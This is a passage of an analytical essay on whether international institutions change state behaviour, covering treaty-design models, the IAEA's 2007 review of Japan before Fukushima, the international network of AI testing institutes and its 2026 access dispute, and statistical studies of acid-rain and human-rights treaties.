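Downs and colleagues see domestic politics mainly as a source of temptation to cheat. In a recession, for example, a protected industry may offer a leader more support than voters will take away. They suspect that leaders deliberately keep the penalties in trade agreements low because each expects to need to cheat one day. In Dai's model, other groups can press leaders to comply, but their pressure may not grow enough as an agreement gets deeper. If a stricter limit on sewage doubled what each opponent of the treatment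 plant stood to lose, the supporters' stake would have to rise by more than half for them to stay ahead, even with the readings published. It might not, since swimmers gain much less from making safe water cleaner than from making dirty water safe. So even a large domestic penalty may not grow with the depth of an agreement.

### Treaties written for an election

Negotiating a treaty is slow and expensive, yet democracies sign many environmental treaties that they may not keep. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2016), the economists Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad explain this by arguing that a treaty can help the government win the next election if only one political party would keep it.

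In the game, the home government first negotiates with a foreign country that suffers from the home country's pollution, and they agree on a cut and a sanction for not making it. A green party and a brown party then contest an election, and the winner decides whether to make the cut or take the sanction. Without a treaty, everyone in the home country would rather keep polluting, though the green party minds the cut less than the others do.

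Suppose the cut costs the green party 2, the median voter 5 and the brown party 8. The median voter is the voter in the middle of the range, whose vote decides a close election. Each party complies if the sanction would cost it more than the cut would.

| Sanction | Green party in office | Brown party in office | Cost to median voter under green | Cost to median voter under brown | Party the treaty helps |
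|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Refuses | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 4 | Complies | Refuses | 5 | 4 | Brown |
| 6 | Complies | Refuses | 5 | 6 | Green |
| 9 | Complies | Complies | 5 | 5 | Neither |

A sanction of 6 helps a green incumbent because the median voter would rather pay 5 for the cut than 6 for the sanction, and only the green party will make the cut. With a sanction of 4, the voter would rather take the sanction, and only the brown party will do that. With a sanction of 9, both parties comply, so the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer either party. Battaglini and Harstad call a treaty strong if both parties would comply with it and weak if only the green party would. A weak treaty in their sense may therefore have a sanction, but one too small to make every government comply.

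An incumbent who cares only about winning will choose a more extreme sanction than 6 or 4. A green government would raise it to 8, the highest sanction the brown party would accept rather than comply, and the voter would be better off by 3 under the green party. A brown government would lower it to 2, the lowest sanction that still makes the green party comply, and the voter would be better off by 3 under the brown party. If each unit of advantage adds five percentage points to the chance of winning, either government can raise its chance from 50 to 65 percent.

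A government that signs a weak treaty risks losing the election to the other party. It accepts this risk if it values office highly enough, and otherwise it signs a strong treaty or none. A weak treaty is never the best choice for the median voter and the foreign country together. They would do better with a strong treaty when the foreign country suffers a lot from the pollution, and with no treaty when it suffers little. Electoral motives can therefore produce too few strong treaties and too many treaties overall.

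The same motives make the promised cuts too large. Let the treaty set the size of the cut, and suppose that each unit costs the green government 2. The foreign country values one more unit at 12 minus a fifth of the cut already made. In a strong treaty the two would settle on a cut of 50, where the last unit is worth exactly what it costs (12 − 50/5 = 2). In a weak treaty they know that a brown government will stop short of the target, say by 10 units. If the green party has a 60 percent chance of winning, the target T has to satisfy

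0.6 × (12 − T/5) + 0.4 × (12 − (T − 10)/5) = 2

which gives T = 54. The green party would cut 54 and the brown party 44, so the expected cut is still 50 (0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 44). The headline target has gone up because the negotiators are making allowance for a government that won't meet it. As office becomes more valuable, the gap between the target and what a brown government delivers gets wider.

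Battaglini and Harstad see this in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. American negotiators had aimed to return emissions to their 1990 level, until Vice President Al Gore, who was planning to run for president, pushed them towards a 7 percent cut that the Senate was very unlikely to approve. The next president, George W. Bush, dropped plans to ratify the treaty. In Canada, a Liberal government ratified a 6 percent cut, its Conservative successor largely ignored it, and the country withdrew in 2011. In New Zealand and Australia, conservative governments negotiated the treaty and Labour governments ratified it. The cases fit the theory rather well, but Battaglini and Harstad picked them knowing how they had turned out. An ordinary change of government would also produce much the same record, even if no one had designed the treaty to win votes.

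None of this depends on a formal sanction. In an extension of the model, the only penalty for breaking the treaty is reputational damage, and the government can invest in green technology that makes the cut cheaper for everybody. A party's decision depends on the sum of the reputational damage and the investment. If the reputational damage is 1, a green government that wants a total of 8 invests 7. If campaigners raise the damage to 1.5, the government invests 6.5 instead, so the extra shaming replaces some of the investment and compliance does not change. More shaming can make a difference if the government was already close to preferring a strong treaty, or none. The extension works even if there is no reputational damage, because enough investment can make the green party want the cut for its own sake.

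In a first test of the theory, Battaglini and Harstad looked at 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties signed between 1976 and 2001. Democracies were more likely than other countries to sign within five years, as the theory predicts, but this might also be because their citizens care more about the environment.

In their second test, Battaglini and Harstad examine whether treaties reduce emissions less in democracies, using the carbon dioxide emissions of 143 countries from 1960 to 2011 and seven agreements on air pollution. In a simple comparison across countries, treaties appear to reduce emissions more in democracies, which goes against their theory. They then compare each country with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as the quality of their courts. In this comparison, each additional treaty is associated with lower emissions, but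 the reduction is smaller in democracies, as they predicted.

That is thin support, because the sign of the result depends on the method. Comparing a country with its own past also can't rule out other causes that change over time, such as a government that signs a treaty and closes coal plants for unrelated reasons. The test compares democracies with other countries, but the theory is about weak and strong treaties. Battaglini and Harstad themselves call the evidence preliminary. If the second version is right, these treaties did reduce emissions, which counts against the view that agreements of this kind change nothing.

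People who expect domestic groups to enforce agreements can accept much of this theory, because voters do some of the enforcing in it. When the sanction is 6, the median voter wants the country to keep the treaty and leans towards the party that will. In the model, nobody would make the cut without a treaty, so even a weak treaty has an effect whenever the green party wins. The theory explains why a later government may repudiate an agreement, but it does not show that the agreement has no effect.

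The two models differ most in who gains from compliance. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, everyone at home would rather pollute, and the benefits of compliance go abroad. Dai assumes that some people at home also gain, and want compliance whatever foreigners think. Battaglini and Harstad's voters also know what the treaty says and what each party will do about it, so an institution that publishes information can't tell them anything useful. In Dai's model, supporters of compliance may lose for no other reason than that they don't know about the breach.

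The sceptics make the more realistic assumption about who designs the treaty. Dai mostly asks how a government responds to an existing agreement, while Battaglini and Harstad assume the government writes it with voters in mind. A government that fears domestic groups can likewise design the agreement to leave out whatever those groups would find most useful.

### Pledges that tell voters nothing

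Governments supply much of the information an institution publishes, so they can also shape it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country chooses its own target and the UN publishes it. Justin Melnick, a political scientist who built two models of such arrangements as a doctoral candidate at New York University, argues that publishing the targets may remove a reason for countries to do more.

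*Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics* (Melnick 2024) models competent leaders, who can cut pollution easily, and incompetent ones, who find it hard. Voters want a competent leader but see only results, which depend partly on the leader's effort and partly on luck. Because good results make a leader look competent, both types work harder than they otherwise would. For example, competent leaders might raise their effort from 1 to 1.3, and incompetent ones from 0.5 to 0.7.

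Now suppose an international organisation asks each leader how much they can do, recommends a matching level of effort, and publishes the answers. If the answers are honest, voters know who is competent before the leaders do any work. Extra effort no longer wins votes, and the organisation can't compel it. The leaders go back to 1 and 0.5, so the commitments are less ambitious and total effort is lower than it would be without the organisation.

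Melnick recognises that honesty is a demanding condition. Incompetent leaders lose votes by admitting their incompetence, so they won't report truthfully if holding office is valuable enough. They also have less reason to join the agreement, unless voters care mainly about other issues. Competent leaders always want to join, since they can win the same recognition with less work.

*Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick 2025) presents the later model, which leaves out the honest reports. In it, honest leaders share the median voter's preferences, while captured leaders also serve an interest group such as the fossil fuel industry. Leaders lose nothing by making a pledge, so captured leaders copy honest ones. Honest leaders then have a reason to pledge something different, which captured leaders have a reason to copy in turn. The only stable outcome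 is for both kinds to make ambitious pledges equally often. Voters therefore learn nothing from the pledges and still judge leaders by results, so leaders make exactly the same effort as they would without the organisation.

Reporting the pledges more accurately doesn't help, because the pledges themselves are uninformative. But the later result is milder than the earlier one, in which the organisation did harm. The difference depends on whether leaders reveal or hide what they are like. Neither paper tests its model on data, though Melnick thinks the vagueness of many climate pledges fits the later model.

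He also thinks earlier theories, including Dai's, deal with how voters react when an institution reveals a breach but take it for granted that the institution has the information. If leaders supply that information and expect voters to read it, they will adjust what they supply.

One reply is that Dai has a different kind of information in mind. The institution in Melnick's models is much closer to a secretariat that publishes ministers' plans for clean beaches than to one that publishes the bacteria count at every beach. The count shows what a government has done, and a minister can't improve it by choosing her words carefully. Moreover, in fire-alarm monitoring the information comes from victims and NGOs, who have their own reasons to contradict the government. Melnick himself comes close to this position when he suggests that international organisations help voters see what governments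 have delivered.

The distinction matters for AI because the Hiroshima framework relies on self-reporting, as the Council of Europe convention would. The models apply only loosely to company executives, because they don't stand for election, but readers of their reports similarly struggle to tell a careful developer from one that has learned to sound careful.

Better measurement also has limits in Melnick's later model, where leaders try hardest when voters can judge results fairly well but not perfectly. Effort hardly affects the vote if results are mostly noise. It also matters little if results are almost perfectly clear, because voters can then tell the two kinds of leader apart and a little extra work won't change their minds.

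This follows from an assumption about why people vote as they do. Melnick's voters look ahead and use past results only to judge what kind of leader they have, so once they know that, further effort wins the leader no more votes. The groups in Dai's model reward or punish compliance itself. If the hotel owner votes against any government that lets sewage into the bay, the government still gains her vote by building the plant, even if she already knows how able and honest its ministers are.

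## The case that officials and experts carry international rules home

In most of the arguments so far, a government complies because someone could punish it for not complying. Other scholars look at the people who carry out the rules, such as chemists who test water and engineers who inspect reactors. These people mostly want to do their jobs well, and they know their counterparts abroad and care about their opinions. If they have enough influence at home, an international rule can change policy without a campaign or an election.

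### Help, expertise and professional ties

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes preferred helping states that break rules to punishing them. They argued that an institution should collect reports from its members, check them, and ask any government that has fallen behind to explain itself. If the rule is unclear, an agreed procedure can settle what it means. If the ministry has no laboratory, other members can help pay for one. If the government is making excuses, it has to keep defending them to experts. Chayes and Chayes thought this would usually be enough, because a modern state depends on being a member in good standing of many organisations. In the bathing-water example, the secretariat would send the town a chemist before giving any table to the newspapers.

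This approach suits governments that want to comply with international rules but lack the capacity. Its value is much less clear when a government could comply but doesn't want to, and Downs and colleagues would add that deep agreements produce more such governments.

The political scientist Peter Haas explained how willingness itself might change. He studied what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, what counts as evidence and what policy should achieve. His main case was the Mediterranean Action Plan, which governments in the region adopted in 1975 under the UN Environment Programme. The UN body gave marine laboratories equipment, training and monitoring work, which made their scientists more useful to their governments. Some of these scientists later advised ministries or worked in them, where they argued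 for wider controls, including on pollution from land.

In "Do Regimes Matter?" (1989), Haas found that governments went furthest where these experts had established themselves in the administration. Algeria at first suspected that pollution control would hold back its industry, but it became more supportive as its own scientists gained influence. But a government that already cares about the sea is more likely to hire marine scientists, so their presence may partly be a result of that concern. Haas's account of the order of events helps address this problem, but it can't rule out a common cause, such as the growth of tourism.

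A transgovernmental network is regular, direct cooperation between specialised agencies of different countries, without a treaty body above them. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that such networks already do much of the world's governing. Their members share information, help one another enforce national laws and bring their rules into line. In 1988, for example, bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries, meeting as the Basel Committee, agreed that international banks should hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The Committee had no legal power, but many of the people who agreed on the figure also wrote or applied the rules at home, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted it. Pressure played a part as well as expertise, because American and British regulators had already settled on a common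 standard and could have applied it to foreign banks in New York and London.

An international organisation can also deliberately recruit such people. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call this orchestration in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). The organisation enlists voluntary intermediaries, supports them with ideas, status or resources, and uses them to influence a target it cannot command. Unlike in delegation, the organisation has no authority over the intermediary. It can convene a meeting, suggest an agenda, endorse good work or pay for training, but the intermediary is free to leave.

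Abbott and his co-editors expect organisations to orchestrate under six conditions:

- The organisation lacks the means to reach the target itself.
- Intermediaries exist that share its goals and have the access or skills it lacks.
- It is the recognised centre of its field, so its endorsement is worth having.
- Its staff are enterprising.
- Its member states disagree about goals, which makes it harder for them to act together to restrain it.
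- Those states supervise it loosely.

These conditions predict when an organisation will try orchestration, but the attempt may still fail. The last two are a problem for using national agencies as intermediaries, because an agency answers to its own government even when the international organisation does not.

### The IAEA's advice to Japan

Nuclear safety should be a favourable case for this view, because regulators have met for decades and share detailed standards, and an accident in one country damages the industry everywhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes the standards, which bind its own operations and any state that receives its assistance. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat notes in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* that other states may decide for themselves whether to adopt them. Many use them as templates for national law.

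The IAEA also sends teams of foreign regulators to review a country's own regulator, if the country asks. People who propose an IAEA for AI usually have its nuclear weapons inspectors in mind, who work quite differently. In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries, with IAEA staff, spent six days reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA had already assessed itself with an IAEA questionnaire, and the visitors compared its answers with the standards, interviewed officials and watched an inspection at a power plant. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes such a mission as a way for regulators to learn from one another, not an inspection or an audit. The IAEA also warned readers not to compare the number of recommendations that different countries received. That is sensible for a review among colleagues, but it leaves campaigners without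 the simplest figure they could use.

The reviewers were polite, and too lenient about NISA's independence. NISA sat within the ministry that promoted nuclear power, yet the reviewers judged it "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. They recommended that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which checked NISA's work. They also found that no regulations covered accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because the authorities considered Japanese plants safe enough already. They suggested that NISA continue developing a systematic approach to such accidents.

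On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. The IAEA later traced what had happened to the main pieces of advice.

| Advice in 2007 | Situation in March 2011 | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a systematic approach to severe accidents | Operators' measures still voluntary | Binding requirements from July 2013 |
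| Clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission | Responsibilities still unclear | One new regulator from September 2012 |
| Let inspectors choose when and where to inspect | Somewhat more flexibility from January 2009, but the law still fixed the type and frequency of inspections | Reviewers raised inspections again in 2016 |
| Have operators send NISA a full report after each periodic safety review | No duty to submit the results | Duty to submit from December 2013 |

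The IAEA concluded in its Director General's report that the suggestions on severe accidents "did not stimulate further efforts". In a technical volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), experts wrote more bluntly that "no effective action was taken". They also wrote that, in retrospect, NISA had plainly lacked legal independence from those who promoted nuclear energy. The one clear improvement before the accident was the move to more flexible inspections in 2009. It followed the discovery that operators had falsified safety records, and the IAEA does not credit its own review with the change.

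There is little reason to think a few more meetings would have helped. If professional ties were enough, Japan should have been among the first to act. It had attended every review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and a Japanese commissioner had presided over one. Its top regulators had also met their counterparts from eight other countries every year since 1997.

NISA lacked the power to act on much of the advice. It could not issue binding regulations, and it had no legal basis for ordering operators to upgrade plants on matters their permits covered. Its staff also changed jobs every two or three years, which made expertise hard to keep. According to the IAEA, regulators and operators assumed that Japanese plants were safe, and the authorities were sometimes unwilling to change a rule or hold a complex drill because the public might conclude that the plants were unsafe. The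 plant's operator had already calculated flood heights similar to those of March 2011, but its reassessment was voluntary and unfinished.

Haas's experts share beliefs about causes, which is normally their strength, but a network of specialists can pass on a mistake as efficiently as a good standard. In Japan the shared belief was wrong. Some of the oversights were also international. The operator's risk studies, for example, considered one reactor at a time, as was common in other countries.

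This case supports only cautious conclusions. The IAEA was judging how its own advice had been received, and any ignored warning looks more important after a disaster. The 2007 team did not predict a tsunami, and nobody can know whether a stricter regime would have led to higher walls or flood-protected generators in time. People also came to remember the review as more critical than it was. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice on independence in 2007, although that year's regulatory review was much milder.

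After the accident, Japan acted on more of the IAEA's advice. It set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, brought its periodic safety reviews into line with IAEA standards, and invited the reviewers back. In January 2016 they found the new body independent and transparent but still in need of more technical competence (IAEA, 2016). They also criticised its inspections. *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), a news report on the visit, cited a Japanese regulator who said that the 2007 team had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted, though Japan had in fact made modest changes in 2009. The head of the new authority accepted the criticism, and World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* that a follow-up mission found improvement. The 2007 review had no follow-up mission. The IAEA could not send one without an invitation,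 and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan complained that the government had not applied for one.

The IAEA probably influenced how Japan reformed, but had little influence over when it decided to. The disaster created the political will, and officials could then use the IAEA's standards as a ready-made text. Weak institutions may often work this way. If so, they would be valuable in a field where the first serious accident is survivable, but much less valuable where it isn't.

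### A network without a rule for developers

AI has its own transgovernmental network. National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them well. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members changed the network's name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, replacing "safety" with measurement, evaluation and science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

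The institutes learn mostly by running tests together. They held their first exercise in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes it in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This is a sensible use of a network, since a Kenyan or Korean tester will notice failures that an English-speaking laboratory would miss. The third exercise dealt with AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, names participants in that exercise from nine of the ten members, all but the United States.

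In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to define what a test is for, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. Two institutes can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one lets it try a task ten times and the other only once. But the guidance is for outside evaluators, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, and it places no duty on developers. A Japanese official could have carried home from Seoul a way to measure a model, but no agreed view of which results are acceptable.

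Some of the influence also runs from the strongest member to the network. The guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2026) noted that the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of the US centre's work, and added that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". This is normal for a national agency, and it fits the Basel pattern, in which the countries with the largest markets did most to shape the common rule. An American developer may therefore follow the network's methods without having been influenced by the network.

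### Access by permission

An institute can do more than compare methods if a developer lets it test a model before release. Britain's AISI has tested models this way under voluntary agreements with the main American companies, similar to those its US counterpart has. In September 2026, the companies' consent proved insufficient.

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September to approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had left Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its testing before a release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested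 them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relayed Politico's story, said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and quoted an official as saying that Washington wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

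The block was a request, and none of these accounts mentions a legal order. It was also incomplete, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The US request that AI developers not share models lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position, though The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* noted that neither President Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies had responded to questions. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* attributes the change partly to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan himself credited a summit with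 King Charles III where ministers and technology executives had talked. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that technical officials can carry on quietly while politicians attend to other things. Britain coordinates the network and has what Business Standard calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but another member's government could interrupt its access with a request. Ministers and executives ended the block, with some help from a king, and none of these accounts describes the network as playing a part.

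On the other hand, the Americans wanted only to look first, not to block British testing permanently. AISI's skill presumably made access easier to win back, since a developer benefits from a competent tester. But testing is meant to find problems before release, and a review that keeps a model from foreign testers for three weeks may use up all the time they had. The home government's consent is also least reliable for the models that most need testing, because a model that can break into computer systems gives that government the strongest reason to keep it from foreigners.

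The reviewers in Japan also depended on an invitation, but Japan's government was declining help with a danger that fell mainly on its own people. With frontier AI, the United States can decide whether Britain gets to examine a model that may attack British systems.

China is outside the network. Its nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing organisations rather than a single testing agency, which Chinese institutions presented around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The link to the ministry gives the association's experts a route to the officials who write Chinese rules, so an epistemic community of the kind Haas described is at least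 possible. Foreign institutes have no agreements with Chinese developers comparable to those in London and Washington, but they often don't need them, because several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computers can then test the models, as the US centre did with DeepSeek's in 2025. Nobody can block such testing, but it starts only after release, when it is too late to withdraw the model.

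### What would count as evidence

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. AISI works with companies on their safeguards and may well have contributed. But developers also employ their own testers and have commercial reasons to prevent misuse, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the improvement they would have made anyway. The figure also concerns only one national institute, and the network's contribution could be smaller still.

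The joint exercises offer a better test. Suppose the institutes test models' safeguards in five languages and give the developers the results. They leave out five similar languages in which the models perform equally well. At the start, the models refuse 70 percent of dangerous requests in both groups. A year later they refuse 88 percent in the tested languages and 82 percent in the others. The general improvement was 12 points, and the exercise would account for the rest:

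(88 − 70) − (82 − 70) = 6 points

The estimate would be too low if a developer's fix for one language also helped in the others. It would be too high if the institutes had picked languages that developers were already working on, but they could avoid this by choosing at random. They would need to do some planning before the next exercise, but would not need any new power over companies.

It would also help if institutes kept dated records of each serious finding, noting whether the developer already knew about the problem, what it changed and whether it did so before release. To credit the network rather than one of its members, researchers would need to find developers adopting a method from the joint guidance that differed from their own and NIST's earlier practice. Mythos 5.1, which was released without British testing, is of limited use as a comparison because it is a single case and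 American organisations had access to it. AISI's account of the Seoul meeting describes methods and open questions but does not claim that any developer changed its practice. A much stronger sign would be a company delaying a release because of a joint finding it had not made itself, when its own government was not asking for a delay.

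## Whether behaviour changes more than it would have anyway

The AI arrangements are too new for good estimates of their effect. European agreements on acid rain and the UN's human rights treaties are much older, and researchers have spent decades trying to work out what governments would have done without them. In both fields, countries that joined tend to have better records than countries that stayed out. Researchers disagree about how much of that gap the agreements caused, and how much exists because countries already likely to behave well were more likely to join.

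### The 30 percent target

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which can drift for hundreds of kilometres before it comes down as acid rain on forests and lakes. According to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, more than 60 percent of the sulphur that fell on Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands came from other countries.

In 1979 governments in Europe and North America signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which contained principles but no numerical targets for cutting emissions. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 percent from the 1980 level by 1993. A separate protocol funded a monitoring programme that collected emissions data and modelled where the pollution went.

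Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, called the regime's method "tote-board diplomacy", after the board that displays the betting at a racecourse. Governments publicly declared whether they accepted the 30 percent target and then reported their emissions, so everyone could see who was ahead and who was behind. Britain refused the target, and critics called it the dirty man of Europe. Levy credited this public comparison with some of the cuts in emissions. Case studies like his can trace how an argument made at a meeting in Geneva reached a ministry, but the researcher still has to judge what the ministry would have done otherwise.

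Most parties reported reaching the target by 1993, and some reported much deeper cuts. Dai's *Why Comply?* attributes such differences to domestic groups' electoral leverage and how much they knew. West Germany illustrates this. Its newspapers reported heavily on dying forests in the early 1980s, the Greens entered parliament in March 1983, and that same year the government ordered large power stations to remove sulphur from their smoke. Much of Britain's sulphur, by contrast, blew over the sea towards Scandinavia, where the people affected, such as Swedish anglers, could not vote in British elections.

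But the German order came two years before the Helsinki Protocol. Domestic politics can explain why Germany did more than Britain even if the protocol contributed nothing. Crediting the institution requires showing that it gave domestic groups something they would otherwise have lacked, such as the monitoring data or a numerical target they could hold a minister to.

*The Impact of International and Domestic Factors* (Sprinz, 1992) found that a country's support for acid-rain rules was more closely linked to the cost of cutting emissions and access to the technology than to international factors such as pollution from abroad. Countries that backed strict rules may therefore have been the ones that could cut emissions cheaply, and might have done so without an agreement.

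### What sulphur emissions would have been

Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, studied the 1994 successor to the Helsinki Protocol, which gave each country its own emissions ceiling. They used a model to calculate how far each country would have cut without the treaty if it weighed only its own costs and its own damage. The treaty's targets were not much more ambitious than that. Finus and Tjotta also concluded that tougher targets would have failed because each country would have gained too much by leaving the cuts to others, which is close to what Downs and colleagues would expect.

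This method tests what governments promised, not how they behaved. It can show that a target was easy, given the assumed costs and damage, but it can't detect a government that goes beyond the target because campaigners pressed it. It also assumes that without a treaty each country would pursue its national interest. In Dai's model a government may do less than that, because the people who suffer from the pollution are uninformed or have too few votes. The institution could then deserve credit for getting a government to do even as much as its national interest requires.

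*Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) used actual emissions from 19 European countries between 1980 and 1994. Countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol cut their emissions substantially, but after accounting for their choice to ratify, the study found no discernible effect of the protocol itself. The data begin after governments had signed the 1979 convention, so if the talks led some of them to start cutting, the study would treat those cuts as ones they would have made anyway.

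Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used data from 30 European countries going back to 1960 to test whether the growth rate of emissions dropped more after 1985 in countries that had ratified than in those that had not. Allowing only for events common to all countries, such as a recession, they found that emissions in ratifying countries fell about 6 percent a year faster. When they also allowed each country its own long-run rate of growth or decline, the estimate dropped to 3.1 percent a year, with a standard error of 2.1.

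That result is not statistically significant, but it is far from showing that the protocol did nothing. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from emissions falling 7.2 percent a year faster under the protocol to 1 percent a year slower. If the central estimate were right, emissions in 1993 would have been about 22 percent lower than without the protocol, because small annual differences compound over eight years. Aakvik and Tjøtta also assigned imaginary protocols at random a thousand times to see how often chance alone would produce such an estimate. The real protocol stood out under some methods of random assignment but not others, and they concluded that the evidence was inconclusive.

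The published version, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (2011), allowed each country's trend to curve and found no significant effect. This avoids crediting the protocol with a decline that was already under way, but it can also hide a real effect. Suppose a country's emissions are level until 1980 and then fall steadily because of an agreement. A curve fitted to the whole period will bend downwards after 1980, and the method will attribute most of the fall to the country's own trend. Governments rarely clean up power stations fast enough to produce the sudden drop below the curve that would count as an effect.

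Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, used synthetic controls instead of the trends. She compared each ratifying country with a weighted mix of countries that had not ratified, choosing the weights mainly to match the country's emissions before the agreement. The "synthetic France", for example, follows France's sulphur emissions up to 1980, and the difference between the two after that is the estimated effect. She did the same for two later protocols, on nitrogen oxides and on volatile organic compounds (fumes from fuel, paint and solvents).

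| Protocol | Target | Actual change | Estimated change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, sulphur dioxide | 30% cut, 1980–1993 | −49% | −27% |
| Sofia, nitrogen oxides | Back to 1987 level by 1994 | 0% | +20% |
| Geneva, volatile organic compounds | Several options, including a 30% cut by 1999 | −37.5% | −20.5% |

On these figures, the ratifying countries would nearly have met the Helsinki target without the agreement, yet the agreement still accounts for 22 of the 49 points. Meeting the Sofia target meant avoiding a 20 percent rise, even though it only required countries to return to their starting level.

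Emissions fell further than in the synthetic version in eleven of the twelve countries in the sulphur analysis. No single country's result stands out clearly from chance, but the combined result does. In Isaksen's main test, the probability of such a pattern arising by chance is below 1 percent, though it is nearer 10 percent if emissions in neighbouring countries tend to move together. The estimated effect may be too low, because some of the comparison countries, including Britain and the United States, had joined the 1979 convention. Leaving out all such countries raises the average effect from 18 to 28 percent.

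The main weakness of Isaksen's estimate is its start date of 1980. Emissions were already 23 percent below the synthetic figure after five years, at about the time governments were signing the protocol, and 22 percent below it after ten. If the start date is 1987, when the protocol entered into force, the effect disappears. Isaksen argues that governments were responding early to negotiations they had begun in 1979, but acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more inclined to ratify. Matching emissions before 1980 can't rule out another cause that took effect just afterwards. France, for example, connected dozens of nuclear reactors to its grid in the 1980s under a programme it had adopted because of the oil crisis, and would have burned less coal and oil even without the protocol.

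The protocol as a legal text probably changed little, since most of the extra cuts came before it. The longer process of meetings, shared measurements and public comparison may well have had a moderate effect, but part of Isaksen's 22 points is surely due to selection. Battaglini and Harstad cite the null results as a reason to call such agreements ineffective, but those studies are too weak to support that conclusion. None of the statistical studies shows that any effect came through voters or campaigners. If Dai's argument is right, effects should be larger in countries where the victims of acid rain had more leverage. Isaksen's separate estimates for each country could help test this, but there are only twelve and they are imprecise, so only a very strong pattern would show.

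### Human rights after ratification

Researchers can study many more countries for human rights treaties than for sulphur, but the measurements are much worse. They usually read the annual country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and score each government, often from 1 to 5. A one-point change may mean that torture went from common to occasional, but it doesn't measure how many people were spared. This makes the size of an effect much harder to state than for sulphur.

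Oona Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over about four decades on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings. After she allowed for other influences on a country's record, ratification often made no visible difference, and in a fair number of comparisons it was associated with worse ratings than expected. The results were more favourable among full democracies.

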